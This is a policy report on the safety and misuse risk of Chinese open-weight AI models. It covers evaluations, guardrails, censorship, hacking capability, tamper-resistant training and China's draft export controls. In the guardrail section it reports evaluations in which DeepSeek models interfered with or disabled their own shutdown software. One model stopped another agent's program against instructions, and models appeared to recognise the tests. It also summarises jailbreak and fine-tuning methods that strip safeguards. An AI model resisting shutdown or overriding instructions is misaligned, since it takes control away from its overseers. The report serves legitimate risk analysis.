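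The best published evidence on what a provider's filters add to a model's safety is a Chinese study, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November. It covers the August version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI ran the model with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

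The August model was less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make certain laboratory problems easier for a novice to solve. Concordia AI judged it substantially safer than the April version. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot, and it more often declined to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models.

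When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, however, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With them on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. The scores without guardrails are the relevant ones for misuse of the downloaded weights. Even those may overstate the model's safety, because Concordia AI tested it through an online service and did not retrain it, whereas an attacker with the weights could.

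Companies other than the model's developer can also supply filters. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images. Careful hosting companies can use it to protect their customers at low cost.

In the most widely reported result, DeepSeek's August model interfered with its own shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The guardrails probably blocked some of its attempts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become more willing to stop. Concordia AI's summary of key findings gives no matching figure for the other models, so one can't conclude from the 40% alone that DeepSeek's model, or Chinese models in general, are unusual.

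A month earlier, another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, had found nearly the same rate. Fangcun, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's small V4.1-Flash-1017 without money or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown.

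That drop makes an innocent explanation more plausible. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's drive to finish a job could override caution. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. A model that mostly complies with clear instructions is less worrying than one that resists regardless, but people who deploy agents won't always remember to include them. Both groups caution that the DeepSeek models often seemed to recognise the tests, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

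*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's filtered service with the published weights, run without the filter on another company's servers. Only the filtered version wrote out its reasoning before answering, so any difference in their results may be due to the reasoning rather than the filter.

### Against other open-weight models

In 2025, Stanford ran the same five tests on Chinese and American models for its HELM Safety benchmark. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected the scores, which have a maximum of 1. Most of the variation in scores came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

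| Model | Access | HarmBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Open-weight | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| xAI's Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.84 |

R1 did worse than Llama, the American open-weight model, and better than Grok, an American closed one. On the four tests other than HarmBench, every model scored at least 0.92. Neither Chinese origin nor open weights determined how safe a model was, since Grok scored lowest and Llama scored level with Gemini. The differences between American companies are larger than the difference between DeepSeek and Meta, which suggests that each developer's effort matters a good deal.

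These are old models, and two from China, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, have no score. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports more recent tests, in which the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi compared its own K2-Horizon family of open models with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Each model received the same 88 English-language chat tasks on safety, which produced 16,458 scored answers per model. A further 311 tasks tested models as agents, with GLM-5.2 added to the comparison. The agent tasks included openly malicious requests and hidden hostile instructions, but also harmless work, so that a model could not do well by refusing everything. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the chat answers, and the chat tests did not measure behaviour in Chinese.

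### Political censorship

Chinese models give censored answers on politics. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American reference models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on Estonian security and said that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers". In an article for CEPA, a think tank on European policy, Cook describes that test and cites an audit by the nonprofit Policy Genome and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The audit and the study found distortions in models from Alibaba and Moonshot as well.

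The Swedish-funded study adds that the controls can carry over into products built on the models. It counted about 2,800 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, including one behind a Brazilian legal research service. A lawyer using that service may not know it is built on a Chinese model, and missing information is harder to notice than a refusal to answer.

This is weak evidence of whether a model would help with a weapon, because a model can avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square and still write an attack on a browser. It does show that Chinese developers work to control what their models will say. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, observes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, so companies have had more reason to train for the first two.

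Open weights also give users two ways around political censorship that users of a closed model don't have. Chinese chatbot services block many political questions before the model receives them, but those filters don't come with the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can also try to train away the remaining censorship, just as an attacker trains away refusals.

### What developers publish about their own tests

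Z.ai published almost nothing about the safety of GLM-5.2. CAISI found no results from the company on hacking ability, hidden instructions or safeguards, although Z.ai published scores comparing the model's coding with Claude's. The Next Web reported that Z.ai had no safety framework for the model either.

Z.ai did more with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published its own hacking scores for the model and described its efforts to stop the model from cheating on tasks. Z.ai also said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's results suggest that the controls were still weak after the delay. This is a reason to judge developers more on how their models behave than on whether they have a testing process.

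DeepSeek has gone further than Z.ai by paying for an outside evaluation that it could not veto, and some of the published findings are unflattering. It also promised in December 2026 that future model cards, the descriptions that accompany a release, will list the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the company did not commit to publishing its full safety analysis for the most capable models. Outsiders would have to trust its judgement on those models or repeat the tests.

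The makers of Beam, another open-weight model, published a rating for each type of risk and had Irregular test its hacking ability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, much like comparable open-weight models, is a capable assistant for familiar kinds of attack but cannot carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. The lowest rating for hacking, "Limited", means that a model adds nothing material to the threat from comparable open-weight models. A more dangerous model could therefore earn the same rating once comparable open models are more dangerous too.

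## Does publishing model weights raise or lower global risk?

Researchers define a release's marginal risk as the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, ordinary software and earlier open-weight models. So far the marginal risk of Chinese open-weight models looks modest and is mainly in hacking, where they make familiar attacks cheaper. It could rise sharply in 2027 if an open-weight model matches the performance of OpenAI's best models against a hardened test network in late 2026.

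### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a way to assess marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a model's release minus the expected harm without it. The analyst picks one threat, such as phishing emails, and asks how much of that harm happens anyway and how well existing defences cope, before estimating what the open model adds.

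Developers now use this reasoning to decide what to publish. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with models that people could already use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) concludes that the marginal risk was small. In 2026, Thinking Machines, an American startup, trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they were no more helpful with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* judges that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

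These estimates are rough. Wallace and colleagues could not give every comparison model the same harmful training, which if anything made gpt-oss look more dangerous than the others. They also had to use harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack, and nobody knows how well those predict real harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add to the risk from closed models.

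A bigger problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open-weight model is 10% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, and every developer reasonably calls 10% immaterial. After ten releases, the newest model is about 2.6 times as useful to an attacker as the original baseline, though nobody approved an increase of that size. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk too. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so an American developer that compares its model with "existing open-weight models" is largely comparing it with Chinese ones, and releases from either country make the other's look safer.

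Using closed models as the baseline is also a problem. In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI developed together, Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest testing for open-weight models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. But a closed model usually has filters and an open one may not, so an open model can be more useful to a criminal than an equally capable closed one. And if the closed frontier advances far enough, a model "well below" it could still be very dangerous. It would be better to compare open-weight models with whatever an attacker can actually get. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this elsewhere in the framework, where they recommend treating a given ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

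### How publication adds to the danger

The best evidence of real harm comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use agentic frameworks, programs that let a language model plan and carry out a break-in. The NCSC says the attacks have become cheap largely because these frameworks are easy to get and work with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models.

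According to the NCSC, the attackers are not exploiting new kinds of weakness or gaining abilities that a typical attacker lacked before. The added harm so far therefore comes from attacks being cheaper, faster and more numerous. Because resellers are also involved, some of these attacks would continue even if every open-weight model disappeared. The size of the increase is hard to judge. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at the start of November, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

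The framework that worries officials most is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published on GitHub in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes the FBI's findings that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little technical skill could attack several targets at once. Critics of open weights have long predicted that non-state attackers would gain such capabilities. But Artex works with any language model, so its popularity doesn't show how many attackers use open-weight ones. It also appeared around the same time as GLM-5.3, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in attacks is due to the tool and how much to better models.

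Artex does show how little is achieved by withdrawing a tool after release. Its developer took it off GitHub on 8 October, after criminals had begun using it, but others had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers. A large model is harder to spread than a hacking program because few people can store and run it, but companies and well-funded groups can.

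A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to see how people use the model. How much that matters depends on how well closed providers monitor their own users. Anthropic traced the fraudulent accounts it accuses Chinese laboratories of running, but only after millions of exchanges between those accounts and Claude. Monitoring seems to catch large operations eventually but may miss small ones.

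Users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A clinic that fine-tunes an open model on its own records could make it less safe without noticing. Customers who fine-tune a closed model can do the same, but the provider can test the result and keep its filters running.

### How publication reduces it

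Researchers have learned a good deal about how safeguards fail by studying open-weight models. Thinking Machines credits open weights with three discoveries about refusal training: optimised nonsense text can bypass it, removing one pattern in the model's internal activity can disable it, and it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Developers of closed models can use these findings to improve their training. Attackers can use them too, though mainly against open-weight models, because those are the only models whose internals they can access.

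Researchers don't always need their own copy of a model's weights. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune open models on the company's servers. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* observes that this allows many kinds of research without direct access to the model. If the makers of closed frontier models offered something similar to vetted outsiders, the research case for publishing weights would be weaker. Studying a model's internal activity would still require deeper access, and researchers would need the company's permission for all of their work on the model.

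Defenders benefit as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one such attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated, because hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week (The Next Web reported both views). Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC similarly argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

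For now, open models seem to help attackers more than defenders, at least in running a network. An attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's patient records does serious damage. Defenders have done better at finding and fixing software flaws before anyone attacks. The winners of a US government contest, the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, fine-tuned a model to do this, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for weaknesses. Closed models can usually do this work better, but Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of trusted organisations. A regional bank in Kenya or a volunteer who maintains a software library is unlikely to be in such a group, but can download an open model without asking.

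Supporters also say that publishing weights keeps a few companies or governments from controlling AI. Users can keep a published model even if its maker wants to change or withdraw it, and a government that fears being cut off by Washington or Beijing has good reason to value that. But having a copy of a model doesn't give a country the chips or staff to train a newer one, so publication spreads the use of AI much more widely than control over its development.

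The argument that open releases deter theft is weaker. Spy agencies and criminal gangs would want the best models, which are closed, and stealing one today would put them several months ahead of everyone who relies on published weights. Open releases can reduce the incentive to steal, because anyone can download the published weights and a stolen closed model loses its value sooner when open models are close behind. No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so there is no way to tell whether open releases have deterred any.

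### When one state publishes and another withholds

Publishing model weights in one country affects risk in others. Suppose American companies keep a dangerous ability behind filters, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability L months later. The American restriction keeps unfiltered copies from the public for L months. After that, an attacker can use the Chinese model, even if American companies continue to withhold their own weights.

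The same reasoning suggests that Chinese publication makes open-weight models of a given general ability available roughly three months earlier than they would otherwise be. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in early December was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. The estimate assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same if Chinese companies had published nothing. The true figure could be larger, because some American open models draw on Chinese ones, or smaller, because American companies might publish more if they had less Chinese competition.

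When the lag is short, the leader also risks more by pausing. If American laboratories stopped for six months while Chinese ones kept their current pace, a three-month American lead would become a three-month Chinese lead. This calculation probably overstates how fast the lead would reverse, because followers can copy ideas the leader has already proved but would have to find new ones themselves once they caught up. Open weights increase the risk of pausing, because every rival can build on the best published model rather than only its own.

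### Zero Energy and the time defenders have

The UK AI Security Institute describes the capability lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models may strengthen their systems before similar models circulate without safeguards. Its latest hacking test gives an idea of what they should prepare for.

The test network, called Zero Energy, took five months to build. UK AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168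 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary OpenAI customer can do. This is the right condition for judging open weights, since anyone who downloads an equally capable model could run it without safeguards. The test was also easier than a real attack because the network had no human defenders and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended.

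Adding the lag to each closed model's public release date gives an estimate of when an open-weight model might do the same. GPT-6 Astra came out by 23 October, since it was already in Artificial Analysis's rankings when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro that day. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The shorter lag in the table is the recent figure for general ability, and the longer one is the top of the range for hacking.

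| Closed model | Public by | After three months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 October 2026 | Late January 2027 | Late May 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-February 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |

In early December, defenders had between about seven weeks and six months left, depending on the estimate. The institute's previous company network provides a rough check. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on that network, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed it in July, about three months later, but in only one of ten attempts. An open-weight model might likewise solve Zero Energy once well before it can do so reliably, which may be enough for someone who can afford to repeat a $168 attack.

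The later dates in the table seem more likely, because the jump to GPT-6 Astra was so large. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, reports that success on hard tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" tasks. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. Chinese developers have closed big gaps quickly before, but they would be closing this one with fewer chips.

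Defenders can use even a few months. On the day UK AISI published its results, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A company can take forgotten servers offline and cancel old passwords in a few weeks. Software makers can use closed models to find their own flaws first, and they seem to be doing so. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But each user has to install the fixes, and attackers can study a fix to learn what it repaired.

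The NCSC also says that good basic practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. That advice fits today's low-cost attackers better than it fits the Astra models, since Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and was still compromised. Nobody was monitoring the network. The NCSC finds that current attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may be quieter. A company that has already covered the basics should probably use the window to improve detection, so that someone notices an intruder during the roughly 15 hours a break-in takes. A hospital that buys equipment once a year and can't replace an old scanner by June will benefit much less from the window.

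Developers can give defenders more time by staging a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access in place of a choice between open and closed. Thinking Machines favours a version in which defenders first get access through the company's servers, the public then gets monitored access, and the weights are released only if the evidence supports it. Chinese companies have begun to delay releasing their weights, but only by about ten days to two weeks. That is enough time to fix a few urgent flaws in widely used software, but far too little for most organisations to change how they protect their networks.

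### Does publication speed up the race?

Publishing weights could slow the AI race by making it less profitable to lead. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a model that earns an extra $500 million a month as long as customers have no free equivalent. The company would recover its money in six months, but only half of it if an open-weight model caught up after three. Investors who expect this should put less into the next model.

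So far there is little sign that open-weight releases discourage investment in leading AI models. American technology companies continued to invest heavily in AI after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, though they might have invested even more without it. Many customers still pay extra for the strongest model when a job is hard, so a leading company can earn money even while cheaper models take most of the traffic. A company that expects to lose its advantage within months can also respond by building the next model sooner.

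The evidence that publication helps followers is more direct. R1 spread techniques that are now standard across the industry. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its first Inkling model, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. The American company saved some work by using a Chinese model, and because the weights were public, it didn't need to hack anyone or open fake accounts.

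Publishing weights has probably sped up the race, because it helps the trailing companies and the leading ones have not slowed down. That could change if open models begin to match closed ones on the difficult work that earns most of the revenue, or if investors become less willing to fund models that stay ahead for only a few months.

### Can developers publish a model that is hard to misuse?

Much of the dispute would disappear if developers could publish useful weights that nobody could use for dangerous purposes. Developers first tried to add protections after training. One method, called unlearning, trains a finished model to forget hazardous material, but it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke the best unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers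 could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Larger models need this protection more, because the difference between what a model will do with and without safeguards grows with its size.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tried to keep dangerous material out of the training text. To build the filter, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A simple program then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training text. The strictest version of the filter removed everything flagged. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to let harmless documents back in. Filtering used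 less than 1% of the computing that training required.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and they matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

This is the most encouraging result in the field, but the models were tiny. Each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train by the usual rule of thumb, roughly 1/250 of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge. The attack also used only 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to train each model. A state or a wealthy group could afford to use more if it could find enough suitable text. The researchers tested weapons-related knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and did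 not test whether a novice could use one of these models to make a weapon.

Attackers can supply the missing information themselves, so O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with "circuit breaking", a form of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Each method covered some of the other's weaknesses, but no defence they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the missing information.

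Filtering will probably help less against hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that it suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of laboratory findings that a model learns from particular documents. Hacking relies much more on general programming skill. A developer that removed everything useful for attacking software would have trouble selling the model to programmers, who are among the best customers for Chinese open models. The most promising protection therefore does little about the attacks that the NCSC and the FBI are already seeing, and mainly addresses AI-assisted biological attacks, which have not yet caused a known disaster.

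### When each side is right

Supporters of publication are right about models whose most dangerous abilities attackers can already buy or download elsewhere. Withholding such a model would barely hinder criminals but would deny it to researchers and poorly funded defenders. On the published evidence, Kimi K3's hacking abilities probably fit this description. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks, and stronger closed models were already in use. The case for publication is also stronger when closed providers police their services badly, because attackers then get the best models anyway while honest users face the restrictions.

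Opponents of publishing weights are right when a model would give many people a dangerous ability they could not otherwise get, and when defenders need longer than the capability lag to prepare. Biological weapons fit this description best. A country can't undo the deaths from an epidemic the way a company can restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, and a single mistaken release could be enough to cause one. A developer that wants to publish a model with strong biological abilities should therefore have to show that it filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data and that outside testers tried and failed to restore it.

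Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be acceptable in a society with strong defences and unacceptable in one without them. But a company cannot restrict published weights to well-defended countries. A Chinese or American developer that considers only its own country's defences will underestimate the risk to hospitals and power companies elsewhere, many of which have no government agency like the NCSC to warn them.

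An open-weight model that could reliably solve Zero Energy in early 2027 would meet the opponents' conditions. Few organisations could rebuild their networks by then, and many attackers could not get the same help from a closed model with its filters on. Publishing the same model two years later might do more good than harm, if by then software makers had used earlier closed models to fix their code and ordinary companies had learned to spot an automated intruder.

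## How does China restrict its own open models?

China closely regulates the AI services that companies offer to its public, but it has done little to restrict the publication of model weights. That began to change in October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce proposed export licences for the most advanced Chinese models and told companies to register some exports immediately. Under the proposal, a company that wanted to publish its weights would get the licence automatically. The closest thing to a pre-release safety test is a policy that DeepSeek adopted for itself in December.

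### Rules for services and advice for developers

China's main regulation on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. It applies to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a technical document from February 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and users' rights.

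The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. A company in Shenzhen that launches a public chatbot built on Qwen has to go through this process, but Alibaba doesn't have to do so just to post Qwen's weights on Hugging Face. Most big developers also run chatbots in China and deal with the regulator anyway, so officials have plenty of opportunity to object informally to a release.

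Chinese officials do not seem to have objected to open-weight releases so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so officials must not have considered the release of DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The 2023 measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and Xi called for both openness and control in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. Webster takes this as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

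Webster doubts that Beijing will clamp down once open models help dissidents, though many foreign observers expect it to. Chinese internet users must verify their identity several times to reach a large audience, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger.

Official guidance addresses open weights more than the binding rules do. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency centre published in September 2025, lists two dangers of open models: a flaw in one can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can use one to train malicious models. The framework also covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is voluntary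 and sets no capability threshold above which a developer should keep its weights private.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes closer to doing so. (It is separate from Concordia AI's framework with Z.AI, which deals specifically with open weights.) Its first edition, published in July 2025, introduced two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, after which a developer should add safeguards and limit who can use the model. A "red line" marks a danger so serious that the developer should suspend deployment or even development. In biology, for example, the red line might be a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the yellow line a model that could solve the hardest laboratory problems along the way. The framework is also voluntary, but DeepSeek's new policy draws on the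 red-line categories in the framework's second edition.

### From closed-door talks to a draft

According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials started private talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.AI) took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

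Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials were considering licences for frontier models, according to RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026). The officials also discussed limits on funding for AI startups, and whether to treat the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) noted that the *Financial Times* reported further consultations two weeks later. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* correctly suggested that the measures might be added to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted.

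US restrictions help explain the timing of the Chinese talks. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking ability, though it had lifted the controls by early July. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the talks as mirroring the American move.

The other event was the attempted sale of Manus, an AI agent that became famous in spring 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and banned the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would remain independent. The ministries blocked a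 sale already under way, but a clear list of controlled technologies would let them act before the next company left.

The government also gave officials a new penalty that engineers and founders may fear more than a fine. Under a decree that took effect on 15 September, officials can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country for breaching export controls or technology export rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

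### What the draft would ban and restrict

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 of 2026. The state news agency carried the Chinese text in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 of them and restrict the export of the other 26, for which companies could apply for a licence.

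For AI models, the ban depends on the training data. Companies could not export models that they trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services. Chinese law uses that term for the data most important to national security and the economy. Exports of models trained on "important data", a broader and less sensitive class, would be restricted. These rules would apply to models of any size, as 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, points out in its commentary *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*.

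The draft would also prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws.

The entry that matters most to open-weight developers covers the core technology of large models. It would restrict a model that meets any one of three conditions:

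- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Both 荣 and 玉渊谭天 give the first figure as 10²⁶, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5. Some English-language reports write it as "10e26", which in calculator notation means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷. Several Chinese models already have more than two trillion weights, including, according to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below that threshold, but it meets the third condition because 荣 counts it among the world's top ten.

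The third condition is the hardest to apply because a model's place depends on which ranking officials use, and an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten a month later. But a ranking would cover a small, unusually capable model that falls below the size limits. Companies can check the two size limits more easily, though these will go out of date as ordinary models grow. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

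The draft is more specific about agents. It lists software that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose among at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates for each. It also covers chip design and the technology for linking clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. A Chinese company would need a licence to build a complete data centre of that size in the Gulf or South-East Asia.

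### How the draft treats open weights

Weights that a company has already published would stay outside the controls. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news service Caixin, adds that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. The Commerce Ministry's published answers, which 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces in full, say this would allow export more or less as soon as the company declares it. Only restricted technology can be licensed, so automatic licences presumably wouldn't help a developer that had trained its model on core data.

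For other kinds of foreign business, the ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreigners who send questions to a model on the developer's servers receive only answers, so their use doesn't count as an export of the model. The table shows how the draft would treat the main cases.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through its servers, an app or a website | No export licence |
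| Puts a lightweight version of a model on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Keeps distributing weights that are already public | No export licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
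| Exports a prohibited technology | Banned |

The exemption for public technology doesn't apply to ERNIE 5.0, 荣 notes, because Baidu has kept the model closed. Baidu could sell foreigners access to it online, but would need a licence to install it in a foreign bank's data center. If Baidu first published the weights with an automatic licence, the bank could download them.

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a model above certain limits. The ministry would grant this licence automatically to everyone who applied. But it could later stop granting licences automatically for open releases, or only for those of models with dangerous abilities, without designing a new system.

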